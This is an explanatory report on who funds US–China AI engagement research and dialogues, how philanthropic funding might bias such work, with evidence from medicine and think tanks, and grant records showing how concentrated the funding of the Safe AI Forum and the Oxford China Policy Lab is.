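# Philanthropic funding of US–China AI engagement research and its independence

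## Who does US–China AI engagement research and who pays for it

US–China AI engagement research consists of studies and meetings meant to inform or enable contact between China and the West on the risks and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). A few organisations do most of it. They explain Chinese AI policy to Western readers, write papers with Chinese colleagues, and host unofficial meetings where American, other Western and Chinese experts discuss what could go wrong with advanced AI. Private foundations pay for much of the work on the Western side. Several of them regard an AI catastrophe as one of the gravest risks of the century, and they often favour cooperation between the United States and China to avoid one. Critics with quite different politics have objected that this money shapes the advice.

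### What engagement research produces

Much of the output explains Chinese thinking on AI to Western readers. Chinese ministries, standards committees and institutes publish a great deal about AI, mostly in Chinese, which few Western officials can read. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, for instance, Concordia AI's English-language newsletter summarised recent writing by three Chinese scholars and one institute in an issue titled *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and proposed narrower steps, such as technical exchanges on testing AI systems and a channel for communicating about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted exchanges, but warned that China would not accept rules the United States had defined alone.

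A digest like this saves an official a good deal of reading, but it also involves choices about what to include. All four sources wanted talks of some kind, and a reader cannot tell from the digest how many Chinese experts disagree. The newsletter describes the institute, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, as one of the country's oldest and most respected foreign policy think tanks. It does not mention that Western analysts have long linked the institute to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

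Joint papers are rarer. Yaqi Li's prize essay in China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), maps the field and cites two that Concordia AI wrote with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. One was about international scientific assessments of AI risk, and the other was about AI safety as a global public good.

The meetings are mostly Track II dialogues, in which experts and former officials talk without the power to commit their governments. Track I is diplomacy between governments, and in Track 1.5 some serving officials join the experts and former officials. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two former US officials who take part in one such dialogue, discussed its uses in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman argued that participants can explore ideas neither government has endorsed, and that both governments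 can disown the result. He added that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders who do. Both men have a stake in defending these meetings after seven years of taking part in them, and Hass acknowledged that he had heard scepticism about Track II both inside government and since leaving it.

Deniability also helps to explain why governments rarely pay, because it is harder for them to disown a conversation they have financed. American politics is another obstacle. Li argues that the dominant voices on AI policy in Washington are think tanks that depend on government contracts and defence-adjacent donors and want to keep the United States ahead. Li sees an advantage in private money, too. US–China climate cooperation relied on the sponsorship of presidents and envoys, and it contracted sharply when Trump withdrew that sponsorship in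 his first term. The AI dialogues had no such sponsorship to lose, but the foundations that fund them can also change their priorities.

Concerns about independence are about philanthropists' influence in the West and the state's influence in China. Tsinghua and Fudan are public universities, and the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, includes two agencies with direct government ties. Li, who has held research posts at Fudan and other Chinese institutes, concedes that Western researchers must ask whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis or a state message.

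### The organisations

Concordia AI is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that works with both Chinese and Western institutions on AI safety. Its founder, Brian Tse, advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance and is a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute with roots in Oxford, according to GovAI's profile *Brian Tse*. Concordia AI hosted the conference's safety and governance forum in 2024 and 2025.

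The Safe AI Forum, a US charity, is best known for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. China Focus counts five sessions since October 2023. At the March 2024 session in Beijing, participants from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including self-replication without human control and the development of weapons. The forum began in 2023 with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, as its fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives and administers grants for a project that is not itself a registered charity). FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the forum had become independent and that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined the forum's board in a personal capacity. The forum says its mission is global coordination to minimise extreme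 AI risks. It would hold that aim whoever paid for it, which makes it harder to trace its positions to its donors.

Brookings, also a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They have met twelve times, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president. Their most tangible product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. They published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It commits neither country to anything, but officials on both sides can use it to tell when they mean different things by the same word.

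Carnegie's China AI researchers mainly study how China makes AI policy. Matt Sheehan has traced how Beijing drafts its AI regulations and who influences them, and Scott Singer led a 2025 study of the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Singer also co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, a group of University of Oxford researchers who study risks in the US–China relationship, with a focus on AI and other emerging technologies.

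Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, who wrote the study with Singer, had written earlier on the same subject for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). This Washington think tank grew out of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Engagement research is only part of IAPS's work. Its staff have also studied chip smuggling into China and ways to enforce American export controls, which supports restriction rather than dialogue.

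The same people turn up repeatedly in this field. Li traces former GovAI staff and affiliates to Concordia AI, the Safe AI Forum, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, and sees this as a strength because the friendships would keep contact going if one dialogue closed. Someone worried about independence could read the same career records as a sign that members of a narrow circle train, hire and cite one another, and both readings can be true regardless of who funds the work.

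### The funders

Three of the funders are safety-oriented philanthropies, meaning that reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI is one of their main aims. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has roots in effective altruism and also gives heavily to global health and farm animal welfare.

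The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises donors on which grants to make. A panel of recommenders assesses the applicants, and the donors decide what to pay. Its main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which makes grants and campaigns in its own name. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Tallinn has helped to shape both SFF and FLI, though they look like separate funders on a list of donors. Their funding overlaps less than his role in both suggests, since FLI's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Critics often point out that Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in the AI company Anthropic.

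The other three funders came to the subject from other fields. David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, and his wife Lucile set up the David and Lucile Packard Foundation in 1964. It works mainly on the environment, science, reproductive health and child welfare. The Berggruen Institute, which the investor Nicolas Berggruen founded in 2010, supports work on philosophy and governance and has a China centre at Peking University. Minderoo, the foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, works on issues from ocean conservation to early childhood. According to China Focus, Berggruen and Minderoo fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

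Li groups Berggruen, Minderoo and Open Philanthropy as foundations committed to AI safety as a global public good. This grouping is too loose, because Berggruen and Minderoo have both taken an interest in how societies govern technology, but neither has organised its giving around preventing an AI catastrophe. Classing all three as AI safety funders makes nearly the whole field seem to have funders with the same aim, whereas separating them means that the most durable of the dialogues depends on money from outside the AI safety world.

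### An official user for unofficial work

For most of its short history, this research had no obvious customer in government. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the meeting ended without a joint statement or a specific project, but describes the calm discussion as a meaningful step in itself. Hass called the talks "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which had left each side with its own idea of the agenda. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. No second round of AI talks followed under Biden.

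Trump and Xi reopened official contact on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

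The agreement led to meetings. In September China's commerce ministry reported that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides would also share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit, he said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that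 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Some of this resembles what engagement researchers had been proposing. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao Qian, who works on the Tsinghua side of the dialogue with Brookings, called for exchanges on testing and for an incident channel. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that the think tank's scholars had urged the leaders to restart official talks. The resemblance does not establish influence, since hotlines date from the Cold War and officials could have thought of one without reading any of this research. But the two governments are now negotiating over the subjects that these organisations study, and their officials need definitions, draft agendas and some sense of what the other side would accept.

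Before the breakthrough, Li doubted that any bilateral framework would emerge under this administration. That doubt is now out of date. Li also observed that the people who attend Track II dialogues work largely separately from those who brief Congress, and that no mechanism carries the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions into American standards-setting. This may still be true. The less the research reaches policymakers, the less a slant in it would affect policy. If officials begin to draw on the work, a slant would matter to them as well as to specialists.

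### Concentration, bias and disclosure

People arguing about this field often conflate three questions about its funding: whether it is concentrated, whether it biases the findings, and whether readers can find out about it.

Concentration is the share of known funding, for the field or for one organisation, that comes from the largest funders. Grant records provide much of the data needed to measure it. Dependence is the share of an organisation's whole budget that it would lose if one funder left. Brookings and Carnegie have many donors and would survive losing any one backer of their China AI work, though the project it funded might not. A young organisation with one large donor might have to close if that donor left.

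Bias is harder to establish. A funder might press a researcher to soften a conclusion, but it doesn't need to if it can choose researchers who already agree with it. Because of this selection effect, the field can lean one way even if everyone writes sincerely. Concentrated funding does not necessarily mean biased research, either. A single foundation could fund both dialogue with China and research on export controls, while a dozen small donors with the same outlook could all fund research that reaches the same conclusion.

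Disclosure covers what an outsider can learn about who paid for which work, and whether the publication itself mentions it. The page for the Brookings podcast on the Tsinghua dialogue, for example, credits "a diverse array of funders" without naming any. Such an omission is not evidence that the discussion was slanted. Nor does listing every donor on an organisation's website show that its conclusions are free of their influence, and proof that one foundation pays for half the field would not show that any particular paper is wrong.

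## How funding can bias research, and what studies in other fields have found

Most studies of funding bias look at corporate funding, and few are about fraud. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) notes that research with industry ties tends to favour the industry's preferred results even when nobody invents data or interferes with the work. Incentives alone can produce this bias. Funding can affect what an official eventually reads at several points, from the choice of grantee to the launch of the report, and it would leave different evidence at each.

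### How honest research can end up biased

Suppose ten scholars study whether talks with China reduce AI risk, and five think they do. If a foundation funds only those five, ten years later they may have staff, publications and contacts in government, while some of the others have moved to subjects they can get funding for. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls the commercial version of this "industrial selection", in which a company picks earnest researchers whose views already suit it and then doesn't interfere with their work. If selection were happening, grantees would have held their views before their first grant, and the funder would have rejected applicants with other views more often. Outsiders can usually check what grantees used to think, but not who else applied, because foundations seldom publish the applications they reject.

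A funder also influences which questions people study. A grant programme on how to run a US–China incident hotline will produce papers about hotlines, but perhaps none on whether either side would answer. All of those papers could be correct, and the missing question is hard to notice by reading them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes a similar effect, "industrial distraction", in which companies support real and even important research into other causes of a harm that their products may contribute to. One way to find such gaps is to ask officials or critics what they would need to know before deciding on a policy, and then look for studies that address it.

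Bias in framing is subtler, because two authors can describe the same documents accurately but differently. One might write that Chinese institutions have begun to publish safety frameworks, and another that nobody enforces the frameworks they have published. If funding affects framing, the summaries and recommendations of funded reports should sound more favourable than their findings. A researcher could test this by asking readers who do not know who funded a report to rate how favourable its findings sound, separately from its summary and recommendations.

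Most grant recipients hope for another grant when theirs runs out. Someone waiting for a decision might postpone a paper that calls a dialogue the funder favours a waste of time, or might never propose it, even if the funder has said nothing. This kind of self-censorship leaves little written evidence. Possible signs are that criticism comes mainly from people with secure jobs or from former grantees, and that researchers admit in confidence what they would not say publicly.

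Funders and researchers can also influence which results get attention. A foundation might pay for a launch event in Washington for a report it likes and post a disappointing one online without promoting it, or the author might never finish the disappointing one. To detect this, an outsider needs to compare a list of funded projects with those that were published and publicized. Grant databases provide part of that list, but they rarely record what the researchers originally planned to test.

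Researchers may also support engagement because the evidence supports it. People who study a subject closely often come to agree, so a funder that looks only for competent researchers may find that most of its grantees hold the same view. A grantee changing position soon after a grant would be stronger evidence of bias, as would different results from different sponsors' studies when the question and methods are the same.

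### Two illustrative calculations

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. An official thinks it equally likely that engagement with China on AI is sound policy and that it is not. A think tank then publishes a report in favour. Suppose its authors would favour engagement with probability 0.9 if engagement is sound and 0.3 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the official's belief that engagement is sound should rise to

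(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75, or 75%.

Now suppose the funder chose authors who already liked engagement and would favour it with probability 0.7 even if it were unsound. The same calculation gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56%, so an identical report should now barely change the official's view. An official who does not know how the authors were chosen will still end up at 75%.

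If authors selected for their sympathy to engagement would come out against it with probability 0.1 when it is sound and 0.3 when it is not, a critical report from them should lower a reader's confidence that engagement is sound from 50% to 25%. A critical report from a sympathetic author therefore deserves much more attention than a favourable one. Authors chosen for their knowledge of China, whatever their opinions, might be more likely to criticise engagement when it is unsound, which would make a favourable report from them more informative.

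A second illustrative calculation applies when several reports agree. Suppose n reports estimate the benefit of engagement, each with an error of the same typical size, and the errors of any two reports have correlation r. If the variance of a single report's error is v, the variance of the error in their average is v × (1 + (n−1)r) / n. For m independent reports it would be v / m. Setting the two equal shows that the n reports are worth

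m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

independent ones. Six reports with r = 0.5 therefore count as 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7. Commissioning more of them hardly helps, because at that correlation even sixty reports count as fewer than two.

Correlated errors could come from the field's overlapping careers as well as from a shared funder, so a second foundation that hired from the same circle might leave r almost unchanged. The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that errors scatter around the truth. If selection biases every report in the same direction, averaging them does not remove the bias.

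### The evidence from medicine

Medicine is the best field for studying these effects because many trials address the same question with different sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, Cochrane, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. Only four papers compared findings on harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

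Poor methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they kept track of those patients, and did better on blinding. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). One would expect this pattern if sponsorship affected how researchers framed their results, and a reader who checked only the methods would miss it.

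Companies pay to test drugs they have good reason to think will work, which could explain part of the gap without any bias. Oostrom (2024), *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth funded fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker funded the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without its maker's money.

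Oostrom found that publication bias explained most of the effect. Companies' trials were more likely to be published when they favoured the company's drug, and adding unpublished trials shrank the effect. Differences in dosage, length or patients did not account for it. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. This is unusually good evidence of how funding can bias published research, and it suggests registration as a remedy. However, think tanks have no comparable registry and policy reports have no agreed outcome measure, so their authors have more room for judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check.

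Adding a second funder may reduce this bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials that industry co-funded. The second funder's influence might explain the difference, or companies might prefer to fund trials alone when they expect them to succeed.

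Review articles resemble policy reports more than trials do, because their authors weigh other people's evidence. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers reviews of artificial sweeteners and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of the ten funded by governments or non-profits. The direction of this difference fits the rest of the medical evidence, but fourteen reviews are too few to estimate its size reliably.

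### Think tanks and university centres

Nuclear weapons policy resembles AI diplomacy in that it is technical, concerns relations between rival powers, and draws much of its outside advice from a few think tanks. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation*, examined the donor lists of 45 leading foreign policy and defence think tanks. All 45 had taken money from a company that works on nuclear weapons or from a government that relies on nuclear deterrence. This is less striking than it sounds because 39 states count as relying on nuclear deterrence, including every member of NATO, and some of the donations were small.

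Their interviews are more revealing. In 2020 and 2021 they spoke to nine current or former think-tank staff and four people who managed grants for donors. All but one or two of the staff said they had censored themselves. One said that a donor's pressure had ended a research project, and another described a think tank that closed after its main government donor disliked its work on deterrence and cancelled its funding. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was its power to refuse the next grant.

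Even so, Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that direct censorship was fairly rare and that "perspective filtering" mattered most. Donors rarely changed what analysts thought, but they strongly influenced who could afford to work on the subject. An analyst who benefits from this selection may never notice any pressure.

Thirteen interviews can show that something happens but not how often, and some interviewees were recruited through others, so they may have had similar complaints. The interviewees also disagreed about whether more donors would help. One thought several donors with conflicting interests pushed analysts towards bland consensus, while another thought having several gave analysts more freedom. The study deliberately left out donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons, on the grounds that they give comparatively little. It therefore examined money that supports existing policy,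 whereas safety-oriented philanthropies often want governments to do something new.

In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for a less militarised foreign policy, tallied five years of government and defence-industry funding to fifty prominent American think tanks. Foreign governments gave them more than $110 million and large defence companies more than $34.7 million. The US government gave at least $1.49 billion, nearly all of it to the RAND Corporation. The brief leaves out foundations and individual donors because the institute lacked the resources to track them, so it provides almost no information about the kind of money that pays for most AI engagement research in the West.

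The 2025 Quincy brief states that its data do not imply causation. An earlier Quincy brief, *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman 2023), reported a correlation between arms-industry funding and think tanks' recommendations on the war, and did not try to establish a cause either. Defence money may go to analysts because they are already hawkish. The 2025 brief relies on Egeland and Pelopidas for its account of how donors influence research, but says they conducted "dozens" of interviews when they had conducted thirteen.

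The brief cites Barry Pavel, then a senior figure at the Atlantic Council, who described how the think tank discussed draft reports with its government and corporate donors and added that foundations did not weigh in as much. This is one person's account of one institution, but it suggests that foundations may interfere less with drafts than those donors do. The brief also gives the Berggruen Institute a high transparency score, although all the institute's money comes from a single donor.

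In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) tried to find out whether funding changed what university energy centres wrote. They used a program called VADER to score the positivity of 1,168,194 sentences from the reports of 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. Centres with heavy fossil-fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables, and as positively about gas as the industry's own associations did. Centres that depended less on this funding wrote more positively about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas.

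Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, disputed almost every step of the original study. VADER scores the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so it gives a high score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." When they had ChatGPT score 1,556 sentences from Columbia University's energy centre for their attitude to gas, it rated 24% as positive, whereas VADER rated 68% as positive. About a third of the "sentences" were fragments of tables, headings and footnotes. They also pointed out that the study played down its results on oil, which the centres with less fossil-fuel money described more favourably. Bordoff has a stake in the argument because he works at the Columbia centre, which the study classed as fossil-funded.

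Their objection to the scoring is convincing, but it does not settle whether funding makes a difference. ChatGPT scored the text of only one centre, and a better tool might still find a gap between the two groups. The choice of comparison is a harder problem. Columbia's centre writes about pipelines, sanctions and energy markets, while many of the others concentrate on climate change, so they would describe gas differently whoever funded them. Comparing AI reports by funder raises the same difficulty, because an organisation that runs dialogues with China will write more warmly about dialogue than one that studies chip smuggling. Comparing only organisations that work on the same subject would avoid this, but it would hide any influence the funder had on the choice of subject.

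### Donors with no product to sell

Corporate foundations are legally charities but have companies behind them. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched donations from the foundations of large American companies with public comments on proposed federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. In the year after a donation, a non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company had commented on. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other non-profits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had commented, regulators' explanations of the final rule tended to be closer to the company's comments.

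Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations. Non-profits may change their comments in return for money, or companies may fund non-profits that already agree with them, which lets those non-profits afford to comment. The timing is some evidence against the second. Comments from the same company and non-profit were more similar just after a donation than at other times, so a company that only funded allies would have had to time its gifts very precisely. But even in the second case, a regulator who takes the comment as independent support can become too confident, like the official who stays at 75% when the evidence justifies 56%.

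Private foundations such as Good Ventures and Packard do not sell anything that engagement research could promote, with the exception of Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. But a foundation usually has a theory of change, an account of how its grants will lead to the result it wants. A safety-oriented philanthropy might reason that contact between experts builds shared understanding, that this helps governments reach agreements, and that agreements make a catastrophe less likely. Research that found one of those steps did not work would be bad news for the programme and the staff who designed it.

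The incentive is still weaker than a drug company's in one important way. A company can make money from a drug that does not work, but a foundation that wants to prevent a catastrophe gains nothing from a dialogue that fails to do so, and it could spend the money on export controls or technical research instead. The foundation therefore has a reason to want honest answers, though how strong that reason is in practice depends on whether it treats engagement as one option among several or has built its reputation on it.

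There is little direct evidence on whether philanthropic funders suppress findings. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had published trials of programmes on diet, exercise, smoking, drug use and sexual health. Half of the 208 researchers they approached replied, and 18% of those who answered the relevant questions said the funder had tried to delay, alter or suppress their findings, or had interfered in a similar way. Nobody with purely philanthropic or purely industry funding reported this, which suggests that both groups were too small to draw conclusions from. The survey would also have missed any trial whose funder had prevented publication.

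The highest rate, 28%, was among researchers funded by government bodies other than dedicated research agencies, though the differences between funders were well within the range of chance. These bodies have no product to sell, but they may be responsible for the policy or programme that a trial tests. The cases still show that a funder without a commercial motive can put pressure on researchers, and a foundation that wants its programme to succeed is in a similar position.

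The closest parallel to AI engagement research may be American education reform. Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange studied how the Gates and Broad foundations tried to influence policy on teacher quality between 2005 and 2010, using tax records, congressional testimony by the foundations' grantees and interviews with foundation officials. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Reforming the Education Debate*, they found that both foundations began moving money from local education groups to national advocacy organisations in 2008, and that a growing share of grantees produced or promoted research that matched the foundations' policy goals. The foundations were openly selecting grantees whose work supported those goals, but this does not show that any of the research was wrong, or that the grantees would have said something else without the money.

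The two researchers expected such work to gain influence by introducing concepts, raising awareness, supplying language and reducing uncertainty, according to *Financing the Policy Discourse*, the William T. Grant Foundation's page for a grant that supported them. Officials who adopt a funder's vocabulary may also adopt its idea of what the problem is. *Building Consensus*, a study of testimony at 200 congressional hearings between 2001 and 2015, found that positions on teacher effectiveness converged, and linked this to "idea brokers" who connected people with different preferences. Bridging organisations such as Concordia AI do something similar between countries. Convergence is often the purpose of such work, so it is not by itself evidence of bias.

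The Gates Foundation also paid for research of its own. Education Week (2013) reported that the economist Thomas Kane received a $45 million budget to study ways of measuring good teaching. The project tested the measures in an experiment that assigned students to teachers at random, and they passed. This was a serious test, and the foundation risked the measures failing it. But the foundation paid to learn whether good teachers can be identified, which its strategy depended on knowing first. Whether rating teachers improves schools is a separate question. A well-designed study of how to run a US–China dialogue could likewise leave open whether the dialogue makes anyone safer.

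According to the Wilson Center, the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations stopped funding work on nuclear risk because they saw few chances to change policy, and Hewlett and MacArthur left more recently for lack of measurable progress. These exits suggest that foundations can respond to disappointing results and don't only want to hear good news. They also give grantees a reason to report progress, since an honest account of a stalled dialogue might lose them the next grant. MacArthur was one of only two large foundations in the nuclear field when it announced its departure in 2021, so researchers who lost its support had few similar funders to turn to.

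## What grant records show about the concentration of funding

Engagement researchers could be as exposed to a funder's departure as MacArthur's nuclear grantees were, depending on who else pays for their work. Several of their funders publish grant records that partly show this. Grant lists usually give the recipient, sum and year, but omit consulting income, private gifts and grants from foundations that publish nothing. A funder's share of the listed money can therefore be well above its share of an organisation's real income.

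### The Safe AI Forum

Listed grants to the Safe AI Forum total $2,697,513 and come from three sources. Good Ventures lists two grants, together worth $1,167,513, that Open Philanthropy recommended for the forum's work on AI policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended two grants from Tallinn in 2024, $580,000 in its main round and $500,000 through a separate Initiative Committee. The Packard Foundation gave the other $450,000 for IDAIS, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

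Open Philanthropy's share is therefore 43%, Tallinn's 40% and Packard's 17%. To express this as one number, economists square the shares, add them and take the reciprocal:

1 / (0.433² + 0.400² + 0.167²) ≈ 2.7

The forum's listed funding came from three funders and is about as concentrated as if 2.7 donors had given equal amounts. Two of the three are safety-oriented philanthropies, which together provided 83% of the money.

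Some income is probably missing. The Safe AI Forum also advises other non-profits, according to its *Our mission*, and may charge for it. But even if the forum had received another $1 million from elsewhere, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn would still have provided 61% of the total.

The total also doesn't show how funding changed over time. SFF's 2025 and 2026 rounds include nothing for the forum, so a donor who had given over a million dollars in one year seems to have stopped, at least through SFF. The forum still held a session in Shanghai in July 2025, and its researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan in March 2026, as China Focus reports. It may have relied partly on the 2024 money, or on the Open Philanthropy grants, which are undated on Good Ventures' page. Still, its continued activity is some evidence that the forum can survive a long gap between grants from a funder that provided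 two-fifths of its listed income.

Packard's support is smaller, and it is unclear whether its commitment is growing. The second grant was half the size of the first, but it came from a regular programme on democracy, rights and governance rather than "Special Initiatives", and Packard called it core support. Each grant lasts twelve months, and a grantee on that schedule is nearly always waiting for a funding decision, which is when self-censorship is most tempting.

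### The Oxford China Policy Lab

The Oxford China Policy Lab has received money through SFF in every year from 2022 to 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list gives these amounts:

| Round | Tallinn | Tallinn, matching pledge | FLI | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, second half | $10,000 | – | – | – |
| 2023, second half | $1,000 | – | $252,000 | – |
| 2024 | $219,000 | – | – | – |
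| 2025 | $480,000 | $239,000 | – | – |
| 2026 | $149,000 | $206,000 | – | $1,246,000 |
| Total | $859,000 | $445,000 | $252,000 | $1,246,000 |

SFF marks matching pledges with a double dagger. According to a footnote, the donor pays them only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. These pledges can be much larger than the grant itself. GovAI's 2025 entry, for example, is $60,000 with a pledge of $696,000, so adding the two would overstate the certain part of the award more than twelvefold.

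Without the pledges, the Lab's total is $2,357,000, of which Moskovitz gave 53%, Tallinn 36% and FLI 11%. If Tallinn paid both pledges in full, the total would be $2,802,000 and he would overtake Moskovitz as the largest funder, with 47% to Moskovitz's 44%. Concentration would hardly change, because both splits are equivalent to about 2.4 donors giving equal amounts.

The second calculation is also incomplete, because the matching pledges Tallinn has paid imply that somebody else gave money too. If he matched outside money dollar for dollar (SFF's list does not give the ratio), the Lab would have raised a further $445,000, and his share would fall to 40%. Matching pledges reward an organisation for finding other donors, but they do less for the Lab's independence if the other donor is Coefficient Giving.

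The Lab's dependence on one person has grown quickly. Moskovitz's grant made up 89% of the unconditional money the Lab received in the 2026 round, and was larger than everything it had received through SFF in the previous four years. If he gave nothing in the next round and Tallinn repeated his own grant, the Lab would receive $149,000 from SFF instead of $1,395,000, plus any matching money it earned. The Lab may have other income, so its actual dependence on him could be lower.

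### Moskovitz and Tallinn in one process

Moskovitz's name first appears on SFF's list in 2026. Until then, he and Tallinn had given through separate institutions. Programme officers assessed applications at Open Philanthropy, and recommenders assessed them at SFF. An applicant rejected by one group could try the other, and grants from both suggested that two separate groups had judged the work worth supporting.

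SFF lists Moskovitz and Tallinn together on 70 of the 115 entries in its 2026 round. The entries total about $29.0 million from Moskovitz and $25.1 million from Tallinn, plus $9.0 million in Tallinn's matching pledges. Very little of this money is for work on China, as the round also covers technical AI safety, biosecurity and research on ageing. But the Lab's $1,246,000 was the fifth-largest sum Moskovitz gave to any recipient.

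The two donors sometimes favored different organizations. Tallinn gave GovAI $552,000 and IAPS $10,000, while Moskovitz gave GovAI nothing and IAPS $465,000. Tallinn's unconditional grant to the Lab fell from $480,000 to $149,000 in the year Moskovitz began funding it. Tallinn may have given less because Moskovitz was contributing, in which case Moskovitz's money partly replaced Tallinn's, but SFF does not publish the reasons for individual amounts.

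Coefficient Giving still makes its own grants, so applicants can still approach two institutions, but they are now more likely to reach the same fortune through both. SFF lists the 2026 money under Moskovitz's name, so a measure of concentration that counts only Coefficient Giving's grants would miss all of it.

### A large part of a project, a small part of a budget

Matt Sheehan's work at Carnegie shows why concentration and dependence should be calculated separately. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years for a project on international AI governance that Sheehan led, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, a third-party copy of the grantmaker's description. A second grant of $443,732 over two years followed in April 2025. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* describes it as funding for research on the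 international AI governance ecosystem and frontier AI companies, which Carnegie obtained through a request for proposals.

The first grant averages about $299,000 a year and the second $222,000. As a rough guess, that would pay for a senior researcher and perhaps an assistant. If Open Philanthropy was the project's only outside funder, the project's funding was as concentrated as it could be.

The same money is a small part of Carnegie's budget. Carnegie spent $47.2 million in the year to June 2023 and $52.6 million in the year after, according to tax filings reproduced in ProPublica's *Carnegie Endowment For International Peace*. Open Philanthropy's grant was about 0.6% of that spending. The second grant is about 0.4% of Carnegie's 2025 budget, which Impala's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* puts at $55.8 million. Impala, which summarises tax data, also reports that no funder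 provides half or more of Carnegie's revenue.

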